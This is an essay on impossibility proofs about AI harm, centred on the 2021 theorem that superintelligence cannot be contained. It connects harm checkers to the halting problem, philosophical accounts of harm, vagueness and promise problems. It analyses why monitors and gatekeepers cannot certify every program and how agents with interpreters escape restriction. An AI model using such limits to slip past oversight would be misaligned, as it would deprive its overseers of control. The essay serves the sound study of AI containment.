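# What impossibility proofs about AI can say about harm that depends on context, interpretation and values

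## How harm enters a proof about programs

Impossibility proofs about artificial intelligence are mathematical arguments that no procedure can do some task people want to do with AI systems. One group, which includes a 2021 theorem about superintelligent AI, concludes that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether running it will cause harm. The mathematics comes from computability theory, the study of what step-by-step procedures can work out, and goes back to Alan Turing's 1936 work. The concept of harm comes from outside that theory, and philosophers and lawyers have long argued over what it means, but the proofs mostly assume it is already settled which outcomes are harmful.

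A dosage table for a common painkiller lists the usual dose by body weight, the largest safe daily amount and the amount at which liver damage begins. A nurse reads it to check a prescription. A parent whose child has swallowed some tablets reads it to decide whether to drive to the hospital. Someone planning a poisoning reads it to choose a quantity. All three read the same text, so it is not obvious whether a proof about "harmful output" applies to this table.

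AI companies face this problem daily. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, describes a user who says they are a doctor and asks about maximum medication doses. That claim can change how Claude should answer, even though Claude typically cannot verify it.

### Programs and the halting problem

A program is a finite text of instructions that takes an input, such as a number or a question, and may produce an output. Because a program is itself a text, one program can take another as its input, as a virus scanner does. Some programs eventually stop, while others run forever, such as one that repeats a step until some number becomes larger than itself.

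A yes-or-no question with infinitely many instances is decidable if some procedure always finishes with the right answer on every instance. For example, "Does x divide y evenly?" is decidable by long division. If no such procedure exists, the question is undecidable. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop.

Strachey (1965) gave a proof in a few lines in a letter to *The Computer Journal*. Turing had once explained a proof to him in a railway carriage, and Strachey had promptly forgotten the details. His version runs as follows. Suppose someone has written a program T that examines any program and answers True if it will stop and False if it will not. Now write a program P with two instructions:

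1. Ask T about P. If the answer is True, repeat this instruction.
2. Otherwise, stop.

If T returns True, P repeats its first instruction forever, and if T returns False, P stops at once, so T is wrong in both cases. The argument doesn't depend on how T works, so it rules out every candidate for T. *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem* (Boyer and Moore, 1982) later gave a computer-checked proof of the same result.

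The result rules out a single method that is right about all programs. A tool that answers correctly about many programs and returns "don't know" for the rest remains possible. Nor does the proof produce a program whose behaviour is unknowable, since anyone who knows T's answer about P knows what P does.

P also has to run T as one of its steps, so the argument needs T to be a program. Mathematicians sometimes drop that requirement and imagine an oracle, a device that correctly answers one kind of question by some unspecified means. An oracle for halting leads to no contradiction as long as the programs it examines cannot consult it. If they can, Strachey's trick works again, and the oracle cannot solve the halting problem for these stronger programs. Imagining an oracle lets mathematicians assume one problem is solved and see which difficulties remain. If an oracle correctly sorted every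 outcome into harmful and harmless, the halting problem would be as hard as before, unless the sorting happened to carry information about which programs stop.

### From halting to harm

In logic, a predicate is a yes-or-no classification of the things in some collection, such as "is even" for whole numbers. Each proof starts from a harm predicate, which classifies outcomes as harmful or not. A checker is a procedure that takes a program and its input and determines whether running the program on that input will cause harm. The proofs connect harm to halting, which is when a program stops. If one program does something harmful exactly when another program stops, then a checker for harm would also determine whether the other program stops.

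Predicting what a program will do and judging whether it is harmful are separate problems. If a program prints a dosage table and stops, its behavior is predictable, but whether its output is harmful is still open. A hospital may class the table as harmless while a school blocks it, and knowing exactly what the program will print does not settle whose judgment the harm predicate should follow. Suppose instead that a program releases chlorine into a crowded hall if and only if a complicated calculation finishes. Everyone agrees that the release would be harmful, but perhaps nobody can tell whether it will happen. Undecidability applies to programs like this one and has no bearing on whether the table is harmful.

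A proof also needs to specify what its predicate classifies. Unruh, in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, argues that an account of harming has to presuppose an account of harm. For example, Ann's throwing a stone counts as harming because of its relation to an outcome, Bob's broken nose. By the same reasoning, a text is harmful only through its consequences. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, similarly distinguish AI hazards, which are sources of potential harm, from harms, which are the resulting undesired outcomes. A predicate defined only on printed text can classify hazards at best.

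### What the word means

Later writers most often start from the definition of harm that the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg (1984) gave in *Harm to Others*, where he asked when the criminal law may interfere with what people do. As Cohen (2018) explains in *Harm*, harming people can mean setting back their interests, or it can mean wronging them by treating them unjustly. Feinberg combines the two senses and defines a harm as a wrongful setback to interests.

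For Feinberg, a person has an interest, or stake, in something if they stand to gain or lose depending on how it turns out. *Harm and Self-Interest* separates welfare interests, such as health and enough money, from ulterior interests, such as raising a family or writing a book. Wanting something badly does not by itself create an interest. Most football fans who have not placed a bet have no stake in their team's victory, however much they want it.

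The poisoner's victim suffers both a setback and a wrong, and the definition requires both. Feinberg imagines a person so frail that a sneeze can knock him over. He suffers a setback, but the sneezer has not wronged him, so he is not harmed under the definition. Nor is a friend harmed when someone breaks a promise to him and by luck leaves him better off, because he is wronged but suffers no setback.

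The word "wrongful" is awkward in a theorem about programs. Feinberg holds in his earlier essay that only human beings can invade an interest, although he grants that an earthquake does enormous harm in the ordinary sense of the word. If so, a program's output is a harm in his sense only through some person, perhaps the program's user or designer. Finding out what is wrongful is also a problem. In Cohen's example, a report that Joe killed Nancy looks like a plain case of harm until one hears that Nancy was trying to kill Joe. Tahzib's *What Is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle* discusses Joseph Raz's view that judgments about harm rest on earlier judgments about people's rights and duties. On that view, anyone who wants to compute Feinberg's predicate would need a theory of rights first.

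Cohen cites two critics who draw strong conclusions from this. John Horton argues that there is no uncontroversial line between harmful and harmless actions, and Ben Bradley would give up the concept of harm altogether. Cohen replies that particular cases can be beyond dispute even if no general type of case is, and that people can reason by analogy from the easy cases to the hard ones. That seems right as an account of how courts work, but it helps a mathematician less, because a proof needs an answer for every outcome.

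Harm seems to be what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, calling Jane courageous describes her as willing to face risk and also praises her. Thin concepts such as "good" and "wrong" evaluate with little or no description. The terms come from Bernard Williams, who in 1985 described thick concepts as both guided by the world and action-guiding. "Harm" fits well enough, because something must have happened to someone, and calling it harm counts it against whatever caused it. Using only the "setback" half of Feinberg's definition doesn't avoid evaluation, because health, his standard welfare interest, is itself a thick concept according to *Making Intelligence* (2022), a paper on IQ tests and machine-learning benchmarks.

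The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives two arguments that bear on whether a programmer could remove the evaluation from a concept and keep the description. Philippa Foot held that plain facts can be enough to justify applying an evaluative concept. For example, anyone who accepts that a remark causes offence by showing lack of respect must accept that it is rude. Opponents reply that a person can agree that something is an overt sexual display but refuse to condemn it as "lewd", because they reject the sexual morality behind the word. John McDowell argued for the stronger claim that no purely descriptive rule picks out the same cases as an evaluative concept, because someone who did not grasp the concept's evaluative point could not predict which new cases its users would apply it to.

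McDowell's argument is contested, and even if it succeeds, it doesn't undermine a proof that only assumes a set of harmful outcomes exists. Mathematically, a predicate is just a set of outcomes, and a set can exist without anyone having a rule for its members. The argument is a bigger problem for an engineer who has to write that rule down.

### Four kinds of dependence

Harm can fail to be a plain fact about an output in four ways, and each can occur without the others.

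Harm may depend on context, meaning the facts outside a text or action that bear on whether it is harmful. The dosage table is a pure case, because if the poisoner succeeds, the death is clearly a harm and nobody doubts that it is bad. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a question about igniting a firework display, which could come from someone preparing for the Fourth of July or from someone building explosives. Earlier models sorted requests into ones to answer and ones to refuse, but OpenAI trained GPT-5 to keep its own replies safe. Whether a reply is safe still depends on context, because the same figures for a firing circuit help both a professional and a bomber.

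*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) is a test built around this dependence. Each of its 115 sets of prompts keeps the underlying task fixed and varies the apparent intent, which is benign, malicious or ambiguous. Across twenty models, the share of sets in which a model stayed safe on all three versions was consistently lower than its average safety score, so a model can look safe on average and still mishandle a change of intent. However, the test has its own harm predicate, because a language model grades each reply for severity of harm and the researchers reduce the grade to safe or unsafe. The wording of the prompts also shows the intent, whereas the nurse and the poisoner may type the same words. Anthropic suggests imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message and choosing the best reply to all of them. This means judging a policy, and some of its results may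 be harmful while most are not.

A proof can in principle account for context by classifying a text together with its reader and purpose. This doesn't settle borderline cases, which competent speakers who know all the facts call neither clearly harmful nor clearly harmless. Suppose a careless pharmacist hands over tablets that are slightly too strong, and the patient feels sick. Ten seconds of queasiness is not a harm and three weeks of vomiting is, but there is no particular minute in between at which the sickness becomes a harm. The patient, the tablets and the pharmacist's purpose stay the same throughout, and nobody disputes that sickness is bad. Philosophers disagree about whether "this is a harm" is true or false at all in such cases. Feinberg's definition has borderline cases too, since an ulterior interest requires a want that is "relatively deep-rooted and stable".

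Disagreement about values is different because each side may find the case clear. Feinberg discusses a man who has become greedy, cold-hearted and vain but is prosperous and content. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus would say that whoever corrupted the man harmed him, since a bad character is a grave misfortune in itself. Feinberg says the corrupter harmed him only if he already had an interest in being good. They could agree on every fact about the man's life and its setting and still disagree, because they apply different standards, that is, different values or rules for judging an outcome harmful.

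Finally, some harms exist only because of social practice. If a forger alters the land register and an owner loses title to a field, the field is undamaged and no one is physically hurt. The loss is still complete and uncontroversial, and it is the same whatever the forger wanted. Property law creates the title that the forger takes, whereas a reader's purpose only helps determine whether a poisoning happens. This is a reason to treat the law separately from context, although both lie outside the text.

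Real cases often mix these. Cohen describes a visitor who enters someone's home and starts an unwanted speech. The setting matters because the same words might be harmless in the street. The harm is to the owner's control over the home, which depends on property rules, and Cohen says it is so trivial that nobody would want the police to come.

There is no agreed list of harms that would let a proof avoid these problems. Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, propose a list of 66 types, from bodily injury to defamation and loss of privacy, but they acknowledge that any such list embeds value judgments about what counts as harm and whose harm matters. They define ethical harm as any adverse effect, intended or not, which includes the sneeze that knocks a frail man over, though Feinberg's definition excludes it.

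The two definitions yield two harm predicates, and a theorem about one is not automatically a theorem about the other. The conclusion of such a proof has the form "for this harm predicate, no checker is right about every program". The same may hold for every predicate anyone could reasonably propose, in which case the choice hardly matters. But if the question of whether an outcome is harmful sometimes has no yes-or-no answer, or has one only relative to a standard, it is less clear that there is a definite statement to prove. A proof may assume a harm predicate, but this leaves open what its conclusion means when no single predicate is given.

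## The 2021 theorem that harm cannot be decided

The best-known proof connecting harm to halting is about superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an AI "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) imagine that people have completely isolated such a machine so that experts can study it before deciding whether to let it out. They prove that no program can correctly determine in every case whether such a machine will do harm.

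Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) had already circulated a first version, also called *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, with almost word for word the same definitions and proof. The 2021 version differs mainly in its commentary, and most of the new commentary is cautious. It now refers to "total" containment, notes that some programs can still be predicted, and mentions approximate methods.

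### The proof

In the authors' model, a superintelligent machine runs a program R on an input D, which describes the state of the world, and the output determines what the machine does to the world. They define two functions:

- Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if running R on D is harmful to humans, and FALSE otherwise.
- Control(R, D) calls Harm(R, D). It blocks the run if the answer is TRUE and allows it if the answer is FALSE.

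Harm(R, D) checks whether running program R on input D would cause harm, and Control(R, D) only adds the step of blocking the run if it would. The runs that a working Control allowed or blocked would reveal Harm's answers, so either both are possible or neither is.

The proof needs one more program, HaltHarm(T, I), which takes any program T together with an input I for it. It has two instructions:

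1. Run T on I.
2. Run HarmHumans().

The authors specify only that HarmHumans() harms humans and takes a finite time. It could be the command that releases chlorine into a crowded hall. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that Harm exists and always finishes with the right answer, for every program and every input.
2. Then it gives the right answer about HaltHarm with the input (T, I), whatever T and I are.
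3. If T stops on I, HaltHarm goes on to its second instruction and people are harmed, so Harm returns TRUE.
4. If T runs forever on I, HaltHarm never reaches its second instruction. T harms nobody while it runs, because a Turing machine, the idealized computer on which it runs, has no contact with the outside world. So Harm returns FALSE.
5. Harm therefore returns TRUE exactly when T stops on I, which makes it a solution to the halting problem.
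6. The halting problem has no solution, so Harm does not exist.

Nobody has to run HaltHarm for this to work, since Harm only has to give an answer about it.

The paper also remarks that a checker would have to simulate R in isolation, because checking for harm must not itself cause harm. The proof doesn't use this remark, and it applies equally to a checker that reads the code without running it. But the remark affected how people understood the result. In 2016, the technology news site Motherboard explained the theorem as a paradox about having to simulate a machine that already simulates everything else, although the proof contains no such paradox.

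### Where the proof assumes something about harm

Harm enters the argument in three places, and the authors explain none of them at length.

The definition of Harm(R, D) contains the test "is harmful to humans". The proof takes this harm predicate as given and shows that the checker is impossible. The predicate has a definite answer for every run of HaltHarm: the run is harmful if the chlorine is released and harmless if it isn't. So the contradiction must come from the assumption that a program can always find out whether the chlorine will be released, not from an inconsistency in the meaning of "harmful".

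HarmHumans() has to be a clear case of harm. Printing the dosage table for a painkiller would not qualify, since its effect depends on who reads it. Even the chlorine harms people only if they are in the hall. In the model, D is supposed to describe the state of the world, but in the proof D is just the pair (T, I), which contains nothing about halls or people. So either HarmHumans() is harmful in all circumstances, or the proof assumes fixed circumstances that D leaves out. Fixing them is easy enough, because the proof needs only one setting in which one act is clearly harmful. It still works if many other acts are borderline or are harmful only in some settings.

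Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, suggest that a text could play this role after all. They compare a chatbot that leads someone to commit a crime to a program that passes dangerous code to an interpreter, a program that runs whatever code it receives. They call the two problems mathematically analogous. But the analogy holds only if the person follows the text the way an interpreter runs code. Most readers of a dosage table do nothing harmful with it, so a proof based on this analogy would have to specify the reader as well as the text.

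The remaining assumption is that running T harms nobody, even if it runs forever. That is reasonable if T only uses up time, but some harms consist of something never happening. Suppose a program has to pay someone's pension, with no deadline, and the pensioner is harmed if the money never comes. If HaltHarm is the program that makes the payment, it does harm whether or not T stops, and step 4 fails.

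The proof is easy to repair, though, by replacing HarmHumans() with the instruction to pay. The new program is harmless exactly when T stops, so a checker would again solve the halting problem. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves a general version of this for any rule that judges programs only by their visible behavior, permitting some and forbidding others. Such a rule must either permit or forbid a program that runs forever and does nothing visible. If the rule permits it, the proof uses a program that silently runs T and then behaves like a forbidden program. If the rule forbids it, the program behaves like a permitted one after running T. In both cases, telling permitted programs from forbidden ones would solve the halting problem.

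### The same proof about printing "hello"

Very little of this proof is specific to harm. We can replace "is harmful to humans" with "prints the word hello", and HarmHumans() with an instruction to print it. T might print "hello" on its own, so we delete its print instructions before running it, which doesn't affect whether it stops. This deletion serves the same purpose as isolating T in the original proof. The combined program then prints "hello" exactly when T stops, so the six steps still work.

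*The Legacy of Alan Turing*, a set of University of Washington lecture slides, describes a programming class in which students must write a program that prints "Hello World!" and stops. The slides prove that no grading program can mark every possible submission correctly. Nobody disagrees about what the greeting is or whose standards apply, so disputes about meaning can't be what makes grading impossible. The proof about harm has the same structure, so we can't learn much from it about harm in particular. Alfonseca and colleagues make a similar point about generality when they cite Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about properties of programs.

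One submission in the slides searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and prints the greeting only if it finds one. It should pass only if the hypothesis is false, so grading it correctly requires settling the hypothesis. Doing so would take a result about prime numbers, which wouldn't help grade other unusual submissions.

### A perfect judge of outcomes

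Before the proof, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that people can write down "a perfectly reliable set of control strategies" which guarantees that no human comes to harm. This makes more sense as a concession about ethics than as a literal assumption, which would grant what they go on to disprove. The concession is that all disputes about what counts as harm are settled and only the problem of predicting harm remains.

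A perfect judge would always know whether an event was harmful, given a complete record of it, including who was present and what they wanted. If she were shown the code of HaltHarm with some complicated T inside, she would know that releasing chlorine into a crowded hall is harmful, but she would have no special knowledge of whether T will stop. On this reading, the theorem is interesting because it means that even complete moral knowledge would not give people a general method for recognizing dangerous code. The difficulties with the concept of harm also matter least on this reading, because the judge has resolved them all.

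The judge does let us confirm harm, if we simulate the program along with its surroundings and show her the record after every step. If the program ever does something harmful, it does so at some particular step, and she will then say so. But we can't confirm this way that a program will never do harm, because one that has done nothing harmful in a million steps may do something harmful in the next.

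Pérez-Acle proves that no method can approve every safe program without also approving some unsafe ones. In this version, a gatekeeper decides which programs may run, and a program is safe if it never performs one forbidden operation. Suppose a method eventually approved every safe program and never approved an unsafe one. One could then alternate between steps of that method and steps of the simulation. If the program were safe, the method would eventually approve it, and if it were unsafe, the simulation would eventually reach the forbidden operation. Together they would be a checker of the kind that the 2021 theorem rules out.

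In *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, a Max Planck Society press release about the theorem, Iyad Rahwan, one of the theorem's authors, describes people who cannot tell whether the containment algorithm is still analyzing the threat or has stopped to contain it. Anyone who checks a program by simulating it has a similar problem, because while the simulation is running, they can't tell whether harm will come later or never.

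Even confirming harm takes more than simulating the program. Simulating a program that prints a dosage table shows only that it prints the table. To show that someone gets poisoned, the simulation would also have to include the reader. Pérez-Acle avoids this difficulty by making the forbidden operation "a specified event, not a model of harm", so the judge only has to detect that it has occurred. In the pension example, an unpaid pensioner might still be paid tomorrow, so without a deadline, no finite record shows that the harm has happened.

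Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million randomly chosen programs. Leaving aside those whose behavior could not be settled, only 1.6% ever performed the forbidden operation. Watching the first eight steps caught all the unsafe programs of length 4 but missed 30.2% of those of length 24. Watching the first 128 steps missed none at any length tested. So random programs that perform the forbidden operation usually do it early. But a program can be written to delay the operation until after any fixed test ends, and these figures don't show how often an AI system would produce such a program.

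### What the judge could know about halting

A checker might do better if it could consult the judge while it worked. Whether this helps depends on what her answers contain.

Suppose the judge assesses only texts of up to 1,000 characters. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are about 10^2000 such texts, so all her answers would fit in a finite table. An ordinary program with that table built in could replace a checker that consults her, and the theorem already rules out every ordinary program. Nobody could compile the table, but the argument depends only on its existence. The same would be true of a judge with a different moral outlook, who would have a different table.

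Franco and Gershenson describe a related case in which compiling the tables is impossible even in principle. They construct an AI agent that is unsafe on some inputs and safe on others. For any given length, the unsafe inputs below that length form a finite table. But no algorithm can produce the table from the length, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem.

A judge of texts of any length is different, because her verdicts might contain information about halting. Suppose she counts false technical assurances as harmful. The text "program T never stops on input I" is then harmful exactly when T stops on I, so her verdict reveals whether T stops. A perfect judge of misinformation about software would have to answer similar questions, so the example is less contrived than it may sound.

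With such a judge, one can build a checker for a single specified act. The checker changes the program R so that it stops if it performs the harmful act and otherwise runs forever, then uses the judge to find out whether the changed program stops. Pérez-Acle proves that with a judge of this kind, known as a halting oracle, this method settles whether a forbidden operation will ever occur. Settling whether a program will eventually answer every request takes a stronger oracle. The halting oracle doesn't help if the AI systems being examined can use it too, because Strachey's trick then works again.

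### Particular programs and arbitrary ones

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research center in Cambridge, replied in February 2021 with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*. The reply accepts that no procedure can check every program, but denies that this makes AI safety impossible, because engineers work on particular programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is predictable, and researchers have proved that a whole operating system is correctly implemented. The reply compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

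I would put too much weight on the word "particular" if it meant only that the program is fixed.

HaltHarm is a fixed program with two instructions. Everyone understands how it works, but nobody has a general method for telling which of its inputs lead to harm. Franco and Gershenson prove the same limit for AI agents, meaning language models connected to software tools. Their agent runs a tool on its input and requests a dangerous program if the tool ever finishes. For some tools, no algorithm can tell for every input whether the agent will make that request.

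CSER's objection still holds, because engineers can aim for a program that is safe on every input. The claim that a given program is safe in this way is a single statement, which somebody may be able to prove. Franco and Gershenson agree that the safety of a single agent could in principle be proven. For any certifier that never approves an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle describes a program that searches for its own certificate and performs the forbidden operation only if it finds one. Approval would make the program unsafe, so the certifier can never approve it. The program therefore never performs the forbidden operation, and anyone who follows this reasoning can see that it is safe, even though the certifier can't certify it.

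Alfonseca and colleagues expected this kind of objection, so they assume that a superintelligent program must be able to simulate any other program on any input, and that its programming language includes HarmHumans(). They conclude from this that the problem of containing a superintelligence is not computable. They add that formal verification, which proves that programs have stated properties, works only for highly restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling. In their view, a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change cannot be so restricted.

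The assumption is too weak for that conclusion. A program that can simulate every other program will still never release chlorine if it contains no instruction to do so, even if the language it is written in has one. Harm is undecidable only if the machine also lets the programs it runs act on the world, or acts on their results itself, as HaltHarm does. Researchers at CSER reply that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. They also point out that a person with pencil and paper can carry out any program, but that people choose what to work out for reasons and are hardly unpredictable in principle.

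Current practice partly supports the 2021 paper. Franco and Gershenson note that today's agents write and run code, browse the web and send messages, mostly without direct human supervision. Limiting such an agent to a list of approved tools does not remove the problem if one of the tools is an interpreter, because the agent can pass it a dangerous program as data. Engineers could still build a more restricted AI, as CSER maintains, but many systems now in use are not restricted in this way.

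Alfonseca told Motherboard he believed that nobody could feasibly guarantee the harmlessness of a superintelligent AI, if one could exist at all. This goes beyond the theorem, which leaves open whether someone could prove a particular superintelligence safe. The paper also states that the best one can hope for is a small but positive error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful. This is true only if every program must get a verdict. Control(R, D) has to allow every harmless run as well as block every harmful one. A gatekeeper that blocks whatever it cannot prove safe never lets a harmful program through, but it also blocks some harmless ones. Pérez-Acle cites a working example, the verifier that decides which small extension programs may run inside an operating system's core.

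Another way to avoid undecidability is to ask only what a program does within the limits of a real computer. A checker can decide whether a program does something forbidden in its first million steps by simulating those steps. Pérez-Acle shows that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this in the worst case. For any checker, there is a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the verdict predicts. If the checker finishes early enough for the program to do this within the million steps, the verdict is wrong. Of eight checkers that Pérez-Acle tried against programs built this way, only the one that simulated the full number of steps was always right.

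None of these arguments depends on what harm means. The theorem requires one clearly harmful act and a way of doing nothing harmful. CSER's reply applies equally to the programming class, where a teacher can grade most submissions by reading them and can require a simple style. Both sides treat the harmful act as known, and in CSER's sample code it is named "unsafe_function".

The meaning of harm does matter for the verification that CSER defends, because engineers can only prove a property that someone has stated. An operating system has a written specification of what it should do. "Never opens the chlorine valve" is also easy to state. "Never gives a dosage table to someone who will use it to poison a person" is much harder, because it refers to what a reader will do later, and the code doesn't contain that information.

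## The same theorem when harm has borderline cases

The 2021 proof assumes a harm predicate that is either true or false of every outcome, but the ordinary concept of harm has borderline cases. In the case of the careless pharmacist, for instance, well-informed people may have no answer when asked whether forty minutes of queasiness was a harm. If an outcome has no right classification, it is unclear what it would mean for a checker to be right about every program. The impossibility result still holds, but it needs a different proof, which has its own weak points.

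### Promise problems

Computer scientists have a standard way to require correct answers only for inputs that have them, called a promise problem. *The Complexity of Promise Problems with Applications to Public-Key Cryptography* (Even, Selman and Yacobi, 1984) defines a promise problem as a pair of yes-or-no conditions on an input, a promise and a property. A program solves the problem if, for every input that meets the promise, it stops and correctly reports whether the input has the property. Its answers to other inputs don't count.

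They were motivated by code-breaking, where an eavesdropper wants to read genuine encrypted messages and doesn't care what the code-breaking program does with a string that encrypts nothing. If the program quickly decrypts every genuine message and returns garbage for the rest, the cipher is useless. But an ordinary yes-or-no version of the task would also require the program to recognize the strings that encrypt nothing. That might be very hard, so judging the cipher by this version could make a useless cipher look secure.

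For harm, the promise is that the outcome is either clearly harmful or clearly harmless, and the property is that it is harmful. A checker must then answer "harmful" about a release of chlorine into a crowded hall. The standard is still very lenient, because either answer is acceptable in a borderline case, such as forty minutes of queasiness.

### A program with two possible endings

HaltHarm causes a clear harm if it halts. But the 2021 proof also depends on whether a run that never ends counts as harmful, which may be unclear if the run withholds a small refund rather than someone's pension. A proof can avoid this question by starting from programs that stop with a definite output.

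Take all pairs (T, I) of a program and an input for it. On some pairs T stops with output 0, on others it stops with output 1, and on the rest it does something else or runs forever. Call the pairs with output 0 the zeros and the pairs with output 1 the ones. A separator is a program that always stops, answers 0 for every pair among the zeros, answers 1 for every pair among the ones, and gives either answer for the rest. No separator exists:

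1. Take any program S that always stops and answers 0 or 1 about every pair.
2. Write a program D that takes the text of a program X, asks S about the pair (X, X), and outputs the opposite digit.
3. Since S always stops, D always stops too. Given its own text, D therefore outputs 0 or 1, and the pair (D, D) is among the zeros or the ones.
4. If S answers 0 about (D, D), then D outputs 1, and if S answers 1, then D outputs 0. S is wrong about this pair, so it is not a separator.

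The zeros and the ones are recursively inseparable, which means that they have no member in common and no computable set contains all of one and none of the other. ("Recursive" is an older word for "computable".) In *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*, Aaronson describes a close relative of the task of separating them, which he calls the Consistent Guessing Problem and which is also unsolvable.

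To bring in harm, let TwoActs(T, I) be this program:

1. Run T on I in isolation.
2. If the output is 0, release chlorine into the crowded hall.
3. If the output is 1, show the number 7 on a screen that nobody is using.

Suppose a checker always answers "harmful" or "harmless" and is right about every clear case. We could then build a separator that sorts any pair (T, I) by running the checker on TwoActs(T, I) and outputting 0 for "harmful" and 1 for "harmless". Since no separator exists, no such checker exists. The proof needs only one agreed harm and one agreed non-harm, regardless of how many outcomes lie between them or what anyone thinks of those.

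The checker's mistake also falls outside the vague region. If D is the program built from that checker, TwoActs(D, D) finishes with either chlorine in the hall or a 7 on the screen, and anyone who saw the result would know which verdict was right.

The proof also applies to written codes of conduct. Suppose a code lets people derive exactly one verdict, "harmful" or "harmless", for every run of TwoActs, by steps a computer can check, and the verdict is correct whenever the run ends in one of the two acts. A program could then search all possible derivations until it found the verdict on a given run. That program would be a checker of the kind the proof rules out, so no such code can exist. Aaronson uses a similar search to prove Rosser's theorem, a 1936 strengthening of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent formal system that can describe programs can neither prove nor disprove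 some statements.

Letting the checker answer freely outside the clear cases does make its task easier. A guessing oracle is a device that solves the Consistent Guessing Problem by unspecified means. *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proves that no single method turns every guessing oracle into an oracle for halting. If a program that consults a guessing oracle stops whatever permitted guesses it receives, there is a finite proof that it does, and a search will find that proof. A halting oracle can tell whether the search will end, so it can recognize these programs. Suppose some method turned every guessing oracle into a halting oracle. We could then rewrite any program that consults a halting oracle so that it consults a guessing oracle instead, and a halting oracle could tell whether the original program stops by checking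 the rewritten one. But Strachey's trick shows that no oracle can solve the halting problem for programs that consult it.

If the verdict on endless runs is open, the 2021 strategy of turning a checker into a solution to the halting problem fails for TwoActs. The separator argument is therefore needed to show directly that the easier task is also impossible.

### Doubts about the premises

Showing a 7 on an unused screen may not be harmless if any adverse effect counts as harm, as in Khan and Prithula's definition. It uses a little electricity, and generating that electricity may release a little carbon dioxide. On a strict reading of their definition, every program that runs on a real computer might do some harm. If so, a checker that always answers "harmful" is never wrong, and the theorem fails for harm defined this way. But this definition is useless for deciding which programs to run.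 Anyone who wants to use it for that will have to ignore effects below some size, or count only harm beyond what any running computer causes, and then the 7 is harmless again.

The theorem applies to people with different standards of harm if they agree about the two acts, even if they disagree about many other cases. This result is stronger than a separate impossibility for each standard, because it also rules out a checker that applies one person's standard to some programs and another person's to the rest.

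The assumption that running T is harmless is harder to defend. Even if T takes a billion years to output 1, the proof requires the run to count as clearly harmless. Suppose every run of more than a trillion steps is clearly harmful because of the electricity it uses. Then a checker for TwoActs is easy to write. It simulates T for a trillion steps, answers "harmful" if T is still running, and otherwise bases its answer on the output. The same program works if such long runs are only borderline, because either answer is then acceptable.

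The proof therefore assumes that a computation can run for any finite time without its length making the verdict on harm less certain. This assumption holds for Turing machines, which use no resources as they run, but it is doubtful for data centers. However, limiting the running time would also make the problem in the original theorem decidable.

A checker that may answer "unknown" avoids this theorem, just as it avoids the halting problem, because "unknown" means only that the checker has not determined what the program will do.

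Suppose, though, that the checker may use a third answer only to report that the outcome is borderline. The only change the proof needs is for D to output 0 when the reply is "borderline". If the checker calls TwoActs(D, D) borderline, the run releases chlorine, so "borderline" is as wrong as "harmless" would have been. Adding a label for doubtful outcomes doesn't help with programs that are hard to predict.

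The opening definition in Even and colleagues' paper allows one more way to avoid the impossibility, though they later assume that a solver stops on every input. Under the opening definition, a solver has to stop only when the promise holds, so a checker can simulate T and wait. If T outputs 0 or 1, the checker gives the right verdict. If T runs forever, the checker never answers, which the definition permits as long as an endless run is not a clear case. The impossibility therefore depends on requiring an answer every time. A gatekeeper does have to answer every time, because somebody is waiting to hear whether the program may run.

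### The result under rival theories of vagueness

Philosophers usually approach vagueness through the sorites paradox. Three weeks of vomiting, for example, is a harm. If a bout of sickness is a harm, surely a bout one second shorter is too. Repeated enough times, that principle implies that ten seconds of queasiness is a harm. Theories of vagueness disagree about what is wrong with this argument, and so about what kind of thing a harm predicate is.

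Epistemicists hold that one of those seconds is the boundary and that nobody can find out which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* describes Timothy Williamson's version, in which speakers' dispositions to use a word fix its boundary. Knowledge requires a margin for error, so someone who classified a case right next to the boundary correctly would do so only by luck. On this view every outcome is either harmful or not, and the 2021 proof applies to "harmful" without modification.

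A question can be decidable even when its answer is unknowable. If the epistemicist is right, forty minutes of queasiness either is a harm or isn't. So if one program prints "yes" and another prints "no", one of them answers correctly, and that is enough to make the question decidable in the technical sense. Only infinite families of questions can be undecidable, and in the proof the family consists of questions about what programs do.

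Supervaluationists think that the way people use a vague word doesn't settle exactly where it applies. They call each admissible way of making the word exact a sharpening. On their view, a sentence is true if it is true on every sharpening, false if it is false on every sharpening, and otherwise neither. Every sharpening of "harmful" includes the chlorine and excludes the 7, so "no checker is right about every program" is true on every sharpening and therefore true.

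The promise version rules out even more checkers. In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, Fine stresses penumbral connections, the logical links between borderline cases. If forty minutes of queasiness is a harm, then forty-one minutes of the same queasiness is too. A checker that called the shorter bout harmful and the longer one harmless would match no admissible sharpening, but it could still be right about every clear case. The separator argument shows that even a checker this inconsistent is impossible.

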